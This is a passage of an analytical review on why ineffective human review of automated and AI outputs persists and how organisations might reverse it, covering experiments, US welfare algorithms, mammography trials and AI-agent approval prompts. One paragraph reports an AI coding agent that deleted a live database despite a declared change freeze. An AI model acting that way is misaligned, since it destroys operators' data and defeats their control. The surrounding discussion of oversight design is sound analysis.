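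A change of staff mainly tests the sunk-cost view. The test is confounded because a new director often arrives after a scandal or with a new budget, either of which could lead to reform. Sydow and colleagues also accept that replacing key people sometimes helps break a path, so one reforming successor wouldn't rule out lock-in.

The spread of the review is the most direct test of increasing returns, but the lock-in and efficiency explanations overlap here. In the earlier example of twenty departments, an economist could say that each department's decision to stay was efficient and still accept that increasing returns kept the departments as a group from moving. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need to know whether the departments would gain from moving together, after paying for the move, and whether anyone could arrange it.

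### Do groups get stuck in the laboratory?

Researchers can create increasing returns in an experiment and observe what people do. The best-known example is *The Quest for QWERTY* by the economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan. According to a summary by HKUST (2010), the Hong Kong university where Hossain worked, 80 participants in groups of four repeatedly chose between two platforms. For the first third of the rounds, only one platform was open, usually the worse one. After that, everyone could choose freely.

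Heggedal and Helland (2014), in *Platform Selection in the Lab*, give the payoffs and explain the game with a story about two buyers and two sellers who must each decide which of two islands to trade on. People do better when more of the other type come to their island and worse when more of their own type do. In one version, after paying an access fee, each person gets:

| Situation | Payoff per round |
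|---|---|
| All four use the better platform | 9 |
| All four use the worse platform | 7 |
| One person moves to the better platform alone | 1 |

This resembles the position of the twenty departments, since everyone would gain if they all moved but the first person to move loses. But according to Hossain and Morgan's own summary, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Do people get stuck on QWERTY?* (2009), no group stayed stuck on the worse platform in 60 runs of the contest. When the better platform arrived late and cost more to use, it still reached 90% of the market after four rounds.

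Heggedal and Helland repeated the experiment in Norway with 108 students and got much the same result with the original payoffs. They then raised one payoff from 8 to 19, the one for a participant who was on the worse platform with both trading partners while their competitor was on the better one. This didn't change anyone's best choice, given what the other three were doing, but the better platform's share fell below 30% in the final ten rounds.

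The groups still weren't locked in to the worse platform, and they didn't settle on the better one either. In the last part of the experiment, people switched platforms between rounds 27% of the time with the new payoff, compared with 4% under the original payoffs. Heggedal and Helland found that people tended to repeat whatever had paid well before, so an occasional large reward was enough to draw them away from the better platform.

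When the worse platform opened first, people were about 11 percentage points less likely to choose the better one under the new payoff and about 9 points less likely under the original payoffs, although the second estimate is less certain. An early advantage can therefore influence people's choices without producing lock-in.

These results count against the idea that coordination alone will trap a small group that knows the payoffs. They are weaker evidence about an organisation with many departments and years of accumulated routines. The participants could switch in any round by paying the ordinary access fee, and five rounds on the first platform gave them no skills, contracts or software to lose. They also knew which platform was better, while an organisation may not know that its review is the worse option. On the other hand, heads of department can talk to each other, which the Norwegian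 students weren't allowed to do.

In *Should I Stay or Should I Go?*, Heggedal, Helland and Neset Joslin (2016) ran an experiment to test a model in which nobody can reverse a choice and each person knows only how much they themselves value the alternatives. Earlier choices strongly influenced people who chose later, as the model predicts, but people were more reluctant to go first than it predicts. If managers behave the same way, a department might hesitate to leave a legacy review even when it would benefit from being the first to do so.

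In *Dynamic coordination with switching costs*, Ballard and Boosey had two players represent units of one organisation that had to find compatible ways of working. When compatible choices always succeeded, players switched less often at the start if switching cost more. Neither compatible pair was better than the other, so the experiment didn't test lock-in, but it does show that a fixed cost can make people keep their existing choices without increasing returns.

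Experiments on path dependence inside organisations are scarcer. Koch and colleagues note that earlier research relied mainly on case studies, with some simulations. They designed an experiment to test the hypothesis that complex decisions make people more prone to path dependence, because people fall back on rules of thumb and may keep using a rule that worked before even after conditions change. This hypothesis is about individual decision-makers, so it is closer to a reviewer's habits than to an organisation's choice of procedure.

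### Six American welfare systems

The closest field study is Dedyaev's *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026), which examines why some algorithms in public welfare end up mainly supporting people while others end up mainly controlling them. Dedyaev suspected a ratchet, in which ordinary politics easily pushes a system towards control but only a strong outside force can push it back.

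The method is process tracing, which means following a case through its documents to see whether each step in a proposed chain of causes left the evidence it should have. Dedyaev described each system at two or three moments, such as its launch and the period after a court ruling, for a total of 14 time points. At each one, Dedyaev scored six features:

- whether the system did what officials said it was for
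- how well people could appeal
- how firmly the law tied people's entitlements to the system
- where a human took part in the decision, and how much influence they had
- whether the agency publicised money saved and violations found, or people helped
- who bore the cost when the system wrongly flagged someone.

The 84 scores were based on 52 documents. For human oversight, a system scored 0 if oversight was absent or nominal, 1 if a person came in after the algorithm had decided, and 2 if a person made the decision with the algorithm's help. Dedyaev judged whether oversight was nominal by how often reviewers rejected the algorithm's recommendations.

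| System | Purpose | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| New York unemployment insurance | Detect fraud | An emergency tool from 2020 became permanent, and appeals got harder |
| Michigan MiDAS | Detect unemployment fraud | It moved sharply towards control, and outside intervention partly reversed this |
| HealthChoice Illinois | Assign people to health plans under Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes | The law tied people more closely to the assigned plan, and the scheme grew to cover about 80% of the state's recipients |
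| Allegheny County, Pennsylvania | Help staff screen reports of child abuse and neglect | No feature changed in nine years |
| Washington State foster care | Support young people leaving care | It stayed supportive, and the legislature twice reinforced this |
| Los Angeles County | Find people at risk of homelessness and offer help | No feature moved towards control in four years |

Dedyaev tested four propositions and stated beforehand what would count against each. The first was that every system combines support and control, in a balance that depends on how the institution is designed. All six cases fitted this. For example, Allegheny, Washington and Los Angeles all used predictive risk scores but ended up with very different mixtures of support and control.

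The second proposition was that systems drift towards control more often than away from it. Dedyaev found no case of managers moving a system back towards support in the ordinary course of business. Such a case would have counted against the proposition. The drift could be hard to see. New York kept a formal right of appeal throughout, but its appeal board began to presume guilt, and the agency could find people guilty of fraud without proving intent.

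The third proposition attributes the drift to what agencies can count. New York's labour department announced that it had prevented more than $36 billion in fraud. When the state's auditors asked for evidence, the department couldn't document the figure and refused to give them the data to make their own assessment. It is harder for a homelessness programme to report the crises it prevented. But Los Angeles and Washington developed ways to measure and report their benefits, so Dedyaev concluded that the imbalance comes from how agencies are set up and isn't inevitable. The imbalance also seemed to apply mainly to systems that punish people, since Illinois didn't show a clear preference for punitive figures.

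The fourth proposition was that a move back towards support has to be forced from outside and costs far more than the original move. The direct evidence for this comes from Michigan.

### One decision in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS in 2013. The system could declare that a claimant had committed fraud on slight suspicion and demand repayment with a large penalty, all without human involvement. It falsely accused about 40,000 people. According to Dedyaev, starting this automated process took one administrative decision and a few months.

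Undoing it took much longer. The *Zynda* lawsuit ended in a settlement in 2017, and the legislature amended the law the same year. In 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled in *Bauserman* that victims could seek damages for violations of their constitutional rights. A court approved a $20 million settlement in 2024, or about $500 per accused person if divided equally. Dedyaev counts nine years of outside intervention and says the system never returned to its original state. New legal limits now apply, but claimants still bear some of the burden of its errors.

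MiDAS was probably less firmly entrenched than the nine years suggest. In Dedyaev's own timeline, the automated fraud findings ran only from 2013 to 2015. Changing the law and winning compensation took up much of the remaining time, which therefore partly reflects how slowly courts provide a remedy. Likewise, the $20 million is compensation for past harm, not the cost of switching to another procedure.

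Los Angeles County made a different choice at the start. If its homelessness model is wrong, someone may receive help they didn't need, at public expense. Staff treat the model's output as one factor in their own judgement, no law ties anyone's rights to it, and outside researchers evaluate the programme. The county still faced pressure to cut costs, because California had spent $24 billion on homelessness in five years while the number of homeless people rose. Preliminary assessments suggest the programme substantially reduced homelessness, but the main experimental results are still unpublished.

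Washington's designers also decided in advance which kind of mistake they would rather make, and wrote that decision down. The legislature strengthened the supportive approach with laws in 2018 and 2022, and the second law added funding. Dedyaev treats these laws as evidence that reinforcing support can be fairly easy, although neither had to reverse an established system of control.

The contrast with Michigan is hard to interpret because the systems have different purposes. Michigan's was meant to produce accusations of fraud, so it could accuse people wrongly, which a programme that only offers help can't do. Michigan could have kept paying claimants until a person had confirmed the fraud, but none of the six cases is a fraud system that works this way. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of that design choice from the effect of the system's purpose.

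### Where the increasing returns are

In the theoretical part of the paper, Dedyaev calls a control-oriented system a powerful source of increasing returns. Such a system produces figures that help an agency defend its budget, and it builds rules into software, so staff can't relax them in individual cases. Once the rules are also in a statute, they are even harder to change.

After examining the cases, Dedyaev revises this and writes that increasing returns "do not belong naturally to the control pole". Writing a system into law entrenched control in Illinois but support in Washington. On this account, the political pressure that routinely acts on the system is what favours control.

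That concession weakens the study as evidence of lock-in, because a constant pressure can produce steady drift without increasing returns. Increasing returns would mean that each year of use made the next year harder to avoid, and Dedyaev doesn't measure that. Entrenchment by statute fits the legitimacy view at least as well as it fits increasing returns.

The findings on human oversight provide even less evidence of a ratchet. The systems moved towards control through changes in their purposes, their appeals and the law. Human oversight and the distribution of error costs stayed much the same in established systems. The study therefore doesn't document a working review that gradually became nominal.

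Allegheny County is closer to a counterexample. Staff there make the decision with the help of a risk score, and published figures show how often they override it. This arrangement lasted through two rounds of commissioned evaluation, an academic audit, a national press investigation and federal scrutiny over civil rights. Dedyaev takes the override figures as proof that the oversight was real. The figures show that staff used their authority, but not how many of the score's errors staff caught.

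The scoring also gives "absent" and "nominal" oversight the same score of 0, which hides the difference that matters most here. MiDAS, which needed no person at all, would score 0, and it would still score 0 if Michigan had added a reviewer who approved every accusation without reading it.

Dedyaev acknowledges several other limits. One person did all the scoring, though the published codebook lets others check it. Dedyaev selected each case for the part of the proposed mechanism it could reveal, so the six cases can't show how common the pattern is. Disputes leave more documents than quiet changes do, which may make drift towards control look more dramatic than it usually is. Dedyaev also makes a factual error when rejecting the idea that crises cause the drift, describing both unemployment systems as products of the pandemic although MiDAS began in 2013.

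By Sydow and colleagues' requirements, the study provides good evidence that some systems resist change and a plausible account of how Michigan's system began. It doesn't show that any agency was unable to adopt better human review, and it doesn't identify a mechanism that grew stronger with use. The main outcome it describes is drift towards control, so it applies to the persistence of nominal review only by analogy.

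### Data that would separate the explanations

The most useful record would be the cost of leaving a review, measured every year from the start. Suppose two offices ask a supplier each year what it would charge to replace the approval step:

| | Year 1 | Year 3 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office A | £400,000 | £400,000 | £400,000 |
| Office B | £100,000 | £250,000 | £400,000 |

By the fifth year the offices look identical, but only Office B's pattern suggests increasing returns. Researchers would still have to find out why the cost rose. The rise would point to complementarity if other teams had built their work around the approval step, but not if the supplier had only raised its prices. Researchers would also need catch rates from the same years to show whether the review ever worked.

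Counting how many organisations abandon their review each year could be misleading. Suppose 100 offices each have a fixed 40% chance of dropping it in any year, and another 100 have a fixed 5% chance. About 22.5% of all the offices drop the review in the first year, but only about 15% of the remaining offices do so in the third, because most of them are those that were always likely to keep it. The review seems to become more entrenched with age, although no office has become less likely to drop it. Following the same offices and their costs over time helps to avoid this mistake.

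Researchers could also test these explanations by comparing the British and EU offices of the same firms before and after the UK's 2025 Act, which weakened the legal case for token reviewers. If the British offices dropped their token reviews and the EU offices kept them, that would support the legitimacy view. If both kept them, law would be a less likely explanation, and researchers would have to look at costs and shared benefits.

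The strongest test of coordination would be an experiment in which an organisation offers departments a method already shown to work, choosing at random whether the offer goes to one department alone or to a group that must move together. In the example of twenty departments, keeping the existing review is worth 12 to each department. A department that moves alone gets 9.5, counting itself as a user of the new method, while each member of a group of seven gets 12.5. If coordination keeps the review in place, the group should accept and the lone department should refuse. If both refuse, a high fixed cost or a legal duty is the more likely explanation. The organisation could also vary whether the review's original sponsor makes the decision, since the sunk-cost view implies that this should matter more than group size.

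## Third point in dispute: what reverses entrenched review?

An organisation with an entrenched nominal review can switch to another method or make its reviewers effective again. Which option is feasible and what it would cost depend on what has kept the review in place. Researchers have studied the reversal of lock-in mainly in theory, simulations and company histories, so most of what follows applies to human review only by inference.

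### Coordination and learning

Arthur expected small incentives to fail once a practice is established, because an incentive has to make up for the whole advantage that practice has over a rival nobody uses yet. On the island where everyone drives on the same side, paying individual drivers a little to change would probably achieve nothing. But if all the drivers change sides at once, nobody has to drive against the traffic. Sweden did this one morning in September 1967, when the whole country switched from driving on the left to driving on the right.

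Other advantages are harder to transfer to a new method. Sydow and colleagues, drawing on Arthur's later work, distinguish practices that persist because of coordination from those that persist because of learning. If coordination sustains a practice, people mainly need to be confident that the others will switch too. But a new method that has to compete with accumulated skill starts behind even if everybody adopts it on the same day, and somebody may have to subsidise it until it catches up.

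### Moving the twenty departments

In the earlier example, a legacy review is worth 12 to each of twenty departments, although each would get 19 if they all used the alternative. Suppose the departments can switch to the alternative one at a time, and each considers only how many departments currently use each method. Each switch lowers the value of the legacy review by 0.5 and raises the value of the alternative by 0.5, so the gap shrinks by 1.

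| Next department to move | Legacy review | Alternative | Subsidy needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 9 | 3 |
| Second | 11.5 | 9.5 | 2 |
| Third | 11 | 10 | 1 |
| Fourth | 10.5 | 10.5 | 0 (indifferent) |
| Fifth | 10 | 11 | None |
| Twentieth | 2.5 | 18.5 | None |

Subsidies totalling 6 bring the departments to the tipping point. The fourth department then has no reason to prefer either method, so a token payment or a polite request should be enough to move it. The other sixteen follow without subsidies. (If each department counted itself as a user of the alternative, the first three would need 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5, and the fourth would already gain by moving.) Management can stop paying once the fourth has moved, because the alternative is then worth 11 to the departments using it. When all twenty have moved, their total benefit is 140 higher than before.

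A small subsidy offered to every department could fail to move any of them. Suppose management offers 2 to each department that moves, which could cost up to 40. The first department would get 11 by moving, with the subsidy, and 12 by staying, so it stays, and the other nineteen do the same. Management spends nothing and might wrongly conclude that the departments are not interested in the alternative. An offer of slightly more than 3 would work, but paying it to all twenty would cost over 60, about ten times as much as subsidising only the first three.

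The calculation changes if the legacy review's advantage comes from experience. Suppose its extra 10 comes from skills that each department has built up, and that the alternative gains 5 with each year of use, up to a total of 10. If all twenty departments moved on the same day, each would get 9 in the first year, 14 in the second and 19 from then on. Covering the first year's shortfall would take 3 for each department, or 60 altogether, and a promise that the others will move wouldn't reduce that amount. Later gains would still make up for the shortfall during the third year.

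An organisation that doesn't know which of these problems it faces could easily choose the wrong remedy. Meetings to get departments to commit to a joint move will solve a coordination problem but not a shortage of skill. If the organisation pays to retrain everyone when the departments were only waiting for each other, it will spend far more than it needs to.

### Waiting for somebody else to start

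The departments in the table look only at how many others have moved so far. Farrell and Saloner (1985), in *Standardization, Compatibility, and Innovation*, studied firms that think ahead. They found that the benefits of a common standard can't trap an industry in an inferior one if the firms have complete information and identical preferences.

The twenty departments illustrate why. Suppose they decide in a fixed order, see each other's decisions, know all the payoffs and care only about how many departments end up using each method. If nineteen had already moved, the last would get 19 by following and 2.5 by staying behind, so it would follow. The nineteenth department can work this out and would move too, and the same reasoning applies to each department before it. The first therefore moves without a subsidy, confident that the rest will follow.

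Farrell and Saloner found that when firms have incomplete information, the industry can stay with the inferior standard, which they call "excess inertia". Similarly, a department head may want to leave the legacy review but not know whether enough other department heads do. If they all wait for a sign that the others want to leave, the review continues even though none of them wants it.

Farrell and Saloner also discuss how far communication can solve this problem. A conditional promise might be enough for departments that agree about the alternative. If seven departments each promise to move provided the other six do, each gets 12.5 from the moment they move, and none risks moving alone. A promise won't help if some departments truly prefer the legacy review, as a legal team might.

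A mixture of cautious and far-sighted managers is probably more realistic. In *Overcoming Inefficient Lock-in in Coordination Games with Sophisticated and Myopic Players*, Masiliūnas models a group in which some people base their expectations on what others have done before, while the rest anticipate how those people will learn. In the example, four far-sighted heads of department would be enough to start the switch. If they moved together, each would get 11 at first, 1 less than before. The fifth department would then find the alternative more attractive, the rest would follow, and the first four would each end up with 19.

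Moving departments one at a time also has a practical drawback that the table leaves out. The payments team and the auditors would have to deal with both methods until the last department has moved. In *Path Dependence*, Puffert explains that when many parties have to coordinate, gradual change can be impractical and rapid change expensive.

### Restoring a choice from inside

Management could avoid all this by ordering everyone to move, though Sydow and colleagues have doubts about orders from above. They also argue that if path dependence means people have lost the ability to choose, the same people can't simply decide to choose again. People first need to look at the practice from outside and find out which mechanism sustains it.

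According to Sydow and colleagues, the minimum condition for breaking a path is that the organisation regains a real choice, with at least one alternative that it could actually take and that is better than its present course. A memo allowing departments to replace approvals with audits doesn't meet this condition if the software still blocks letters that lack an approval. Permission to drop the review altogether doesn't meet it either if having no review would be worse.

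Intel's senior managers were emotionally attached to computer memory, the company's original business, and did not plan its move to microprocessors. Obschonka (2014), in *Integrating Unlocking of Organizational Paths into an Agent-Based Simulation Model*, recounts that middle managers followed a simple rule for allocating factory capacity, which gradually shifted production from memory chips to microprocessors. Senior managers changed the official strategy only afterwards. By analogy, an organisation might adopt a rule assigning reviewers' hours to the queues where they catch the most errors. The rule would move staff out of a nominal review without anyone having to campaign against it, but only if somebody measured the catch rates.

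Sydow and colleagues also describe paradoxical interventions, in which an outsider asks for more of the behaviour that needs to change. A consultant might tell reviewers to approve a hundred copies of old files without reading them. If this felt no different from their normal work, the organisation could hardly keep treating their approvals as checks. If they objected, they would have to explain what their reading normally adds. Nobody seems to have tried this on reviewers of AI outputs.

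Obschonka used a computer simulation to compare several ways an organisation might leave an entrenched path. Simulated employees learn beliefs from each other, preferring people who already think like them, until the organisation settles into a stable pattern. An abrupt change in the environment then makes some of those beliefs wrong. The organisation never escaped the pattern without such a shock, and it escaped more easily if some differences of opinion had survived.

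Replacing the top managers helped in every version of the simulation. Bringing in new employees worked better than moving existing ones around when people learned readily from colleagues unlike themselves, but worse when they learned mainly from similar colleagues. The model contains no law, budget or software, so it can't show how much a new director would achieve at a real benefits agency.

Obschonka's real-world example of new leadership is Liz Claiborne, an American clothing company that did very well in the 1980s and then saw its profits fall sharply. In 1994 it hired an outsider as chief operating officer, who became chief executive the next year, replaced most of the senior managers and changed everything from design to distribution. We would expect new managers to help whether the earlier ones had been locked in, as the simulation suggests, or had been defending their own decisions,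 as the sunk-cost view holds, so a reform like this doesn't tell us which explanation is right.

### Openings from outside

Change can also start outside the organisation. Cowan and Hulten (1996), in *Escaping Lock-in*, studied the electric car after petrol cars had dominated for most of a century. They discuss six things that might end a technology's dominance: a crisis, regulation, a technological breakthrough, a change in taste, the growth of niche markets and new scientific results.

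A crisis is the most obvious thing that can reverse entrenched human review, but waiting for one lets harm build up. Michigan changed its MiDAS system only after it had falsely accused tens of thousands of people of fraud. Legislators can act sooner, as they did in Washington State when they strengthened support for young people leaving foster care.

A niche lets an alternative improve before it has to compete everywhere. Obschonka gives the example of solid-state storage, which manufacturers developed for portable devices such as digital cameras. As these devices needed more memory, capacity grew and prices fell, until the technology was good enough to replace hard disks in ordinary computers. An organisation could similarly start a new review method in a unit where the old one works especially badly, such as one that handles far more cases than anyone could read.

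New scientific results, such as a measurement of how often reviewers catch errors, might also change public taste. People who learned that a signature rarely meant a careful reading might stop finding it reassuring.

Cowan and Hulten also stress that other industries can help entrench a technology. The same may be true of human review, because software suppliers, auditors and liability insurers could have built their own procedures around a person's approval. In that case, one organisation would find it difficult to change by itself, however well its departments cooperated.

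### Breast screening: a replacement tested first

Breast screening is an unusually good example of testing a new way of using reviewers before adopting it. In many European programmes, two radiologists independently read each mammogram. A Swedish trial compared this with a system in which software scores every mammogram for risk and marks suspicious areas. One radiologist then reads each mammogram, or two if its score is among the highest.

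*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers et al., 2026) reports the full results for about 106,000 women randomly assigned to one system or the other. Its percentages cover all the cancers that doctors found at screening or before the next screening was due.

| | Two radiologists | Radiologists with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers found at screening | 73.8% | 80.5% |
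| Reading work, interim results | 100% | 56% |

AI-supported screening did not increase false alarms. The 44% reduction in reading means each woman's images received about 1.1 readings on average instead of two.

The improvement for patients is probably smaller than the percentages suggest. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, but this difference could be due to chance. The share of cancers found at screening can also rise because radiologists find additional cancers that would not have caused symptoms before the next appointment, and some of those might never have caused any.

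Screening programmes have changed only piecemeal. The Capital Region of Denmark began using AI in 2021, before the Swedish trial had reported, and has a single radiologist read the mammograms that the software scores as low-risk. The British government announced in 2025 that it would run its own trial with nearly 700,000 women. Health services may reasonably want evidence from their own patients and equipment, and the full Swedish results are less than a year old, so this caution doesn't show that the remaining programmes are locked in.

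Nobody has shown that double reading is a check in name only. The two radiologists found nearly three-quarters of the cancers, so the trial shows how to replace a check that works rather than one that has failed. But the method would suit a failing review as well. Half of the women still had double reading while researchers tested the new system, and the researchers followed everyone long enough to find many of the cancers that each system had missed. The new system also kept radiologists in charge and gave them more time for the images most likely to show cancer.

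### Approval prompts for AI agents

Software companies have gone further and stopped asking people to approve many of an AI agent's actions. In 2026, Anthropic made an automatic check the default in Claude Code for most individual and team subscribers. The main reasons it gave were that users approved almost every request and that, in a test with dangerous commands, the automatic check blocked 89% of them while people stopped 13.6%.

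The test also allows a rough estimate of how many more dangerous commands human review would have stopped. The automatic check missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. If people had reviewed those 116 and caught their usual 13.6%, they would have stopped about 16 more, or 1.5% of the total. The true number is probably lower, since commands that the software misses may also be harder for people to recognise. Stopping those 16 would have required users to keep answering every routine request.

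Anthropic could make the change much more easily than a benefits agency. It owned the product and could alter the default for most subscribers at once, so no user had to switch before the others. Individual programmers also have few other procedures that depend on a recorded approval. Large companies are more likely to have such procedures, and they had to opt in. The case fits the efficiency view well, because the company switched when it had a better method and changing was easy.

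Another company changed its safeguards after an accident. Ghanem describes a 2025 trial of an AI coding platform in which the agent deleted a live database despite instructions declaring a freeze on changes. The vendor responded with technical changes rather than more approvals: it separated test data from live data, made changes easier to undo and introduced a mode in which the agent can plan but not act.

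Ghanem generalises this approach by proposing that a person decide in advance what the machine may do alone. An action can go ahead automatically if the organisation can undo it quickly enough and the possible harm is limited. Other actions need approval or are forbidden. People would still write the rules, answer for the results and be able to stop the system, but none of this requires them to approve individual actions.

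A benefits office could move its review to an earlier stage in the same way. A caseworker who now approves every output might help write a rule that lets the software grant small claims by itself but never refuse one. The office could use the time saved to read proposed refusals properly. However, an error in the rule would affect every case it covers, so people would need to test the rule thoroughly and check a sample of its results. Ghanem's proposal is also an argument about design, with no results from organisations that have adopted it.

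### Matching the remedy to the cause

The theories and cases suggest different remedies for different causes. No one has tested these pairings on human review.

| What keeps the review in place | What might reverse it |
|---|---|
| Departments are waiting for each other | A joint move, or subsidies for the first few |
| Staff are much better at the old method | A parallel trial, with support until the new method catches up |
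| Other systems depend on the approval | Moving the review to an earlier stage when those systems are due for replacement |
| A sponsor is defending a past decision | A new decision-maker, or an expiry date |
| The law or outsiders expect it | A regulator's acceptance of an alternative |
| Nobody knows that it is failing | Planted errors |
| Switching would cost more than it would gain | Nothing yet, but a date for recalculating |

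Planted errors are the natural place to start because they take little effort and the result affects the choice of every other remedy. They can also be used to test a replacement method. In a parallel trial, the organisation runs the old and new methods side by side and plants equally difficult errors in both. If each method is given 100 planted errors and one catches 10 while the other catches 40, the difference is almost certainly real. If they catch 10 and 14, the difference could easily be due to chance, and reliably detecting one that small would take about 1,000 planted errors per method.

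An expiry date ends a review unless somebody acts to keep it. New York's emergency fraud tool became permanent, whereas a two-year limit would have required somebody to argue for keeping it. A review's sponsor also has less reason to be embarrassed when it ends if everyone knew from the start that it might not last. But automatic expiry is dangerous for a safeguard, since a useful review could lapse because an official was busy. It would be safer to have the date trigger a new test of the catch rate and continue the review until somebody has considered the result.

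A regulator could remove some obstacles with an announcement. In the earlier example of offices facing a fixed fine for dropping their review, each would get 9 instead of 2 if the regulator accepted the alternative as compliance, so each would have good reason to switch even if no others did. Subsidies for the first few offices would be wasteful here, because the fine doesn't shrink as others move. A regulator should still ask for catch rates before accepting a method, because organisations could otherwise replace one ineffective check with another.

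New decision-makers can help most when they know what they are inheriting. If a new director receives test results showing that reviewers catch 5% of errors, along with an alternative and its estimated cost, they can act much more easily before becoming responsible for the old arrangement.

### Making the existing review work

An organisation may be able to improve its existing review instead of replacing it. Suppose a department in the twenty-department example could raise the legacy review's standalone value from 2 to 9. With twenty users, the review would then be worth 19, as much as the alternative would be if every department switched to it. Each department could make the improvement separately without losing any shared benefit. Restoring real review therefore avoids the coordination problem, although it may take more of reviewers' time.

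Ghanem recommends several ways of keeping reviewers effective:

- Reviewers should form their own judgement before seeing the machine's answer.
- The queue should contain planted errors.
- Reviewers should regularly do the work without AI.
- They should be independent of the team that builds the system.

Ghanem cites research in which experts' attention faded when automation was consistently right and recovered when its reliability varied. Planted errors could create some of that variation. If 2% of 10,000 outputs are wrong, adding 300 planted errors raises the share of wrong outputs to almost 5% and adds only 3% more work. The advice to judge a case before seeing the AI's answer has weaker support. Ghanem cites an experiment in which it reduced over-reliance on AI, but in the heart-sound trial, doctors who decided first caught fewer of the AI's errors than those who saw its answer from the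 start.

None of these measures will help much if reviewers still have only seconds for each case. An organisation can give them more time without hiring anyone by having them review fewer outputs. In the earlier example, a reviewer with 100 hours catches 60% of errors when spending five minutes on each output, but only 6% when spending 30 seconds.

| How the 100 hours are spent | Errors among the outputs examined | Errors caught |
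|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds on all 12,000 | 240 | 14.4 |
| Five minutes on a random 1,200 | 24 | 14.4 |
| Five minutes on the riskiest 1,200, if they contain half the errors | 120 | 72 |

In this example, careful reading of a random sample catches no more errors than careless reading of everything. Its main advantage is that it shows more clearly what is going wrong, which may help the organisation improve the system. The large gain comes from selecting the right cases, as when the Swedish software sent the highest-risk mammograms to two radiologists.

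That gain depends on identifying the risky outputs. If the software assigns high confidence to its worst mistakes, they won't be among the 1,200. An organisation could reserve some of the reviewer's time for a random sample to find out how often this happens.

### Removing a check too early

A weak check can be better than an untested substitute. Suppose an office with 200 errors in 10,000 outputs drops a review that catches 10% of them and audits a random 5% of outputs instead. Even if the auditors catch 90% of the errors they see, they will find about nine, compared with the 20 that the reviewers were catching. To match the old review, they would have to examine about 11% of the outputs, and do so before the decisions took effect.

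A second AI system may be a weaker substitute than it looks. Systems trained on similar data tend to make similar mistakes, so the checker may miss the errors the first system is most likely to make. Ghanem cites an experiment in which a majority vote among three AI-written versions of a program cut the average number of failures from about 387 to 131. In another, combining models gave less than half the improvement expected if their errors were fully independent. An organisation should therefore test an AI checker on the first system's real errors as well as on planted ones.

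Keeping the old review during a parallel trial costs money but limits the damage if the new method fails. The organisation can then transfer one type of case at a time, starting with decisions that are easy to reverse, and keep enough experienced reviewers to take the work back. A benefits office might begin with small payments, which it can correct the following month, and leave refusals until last.
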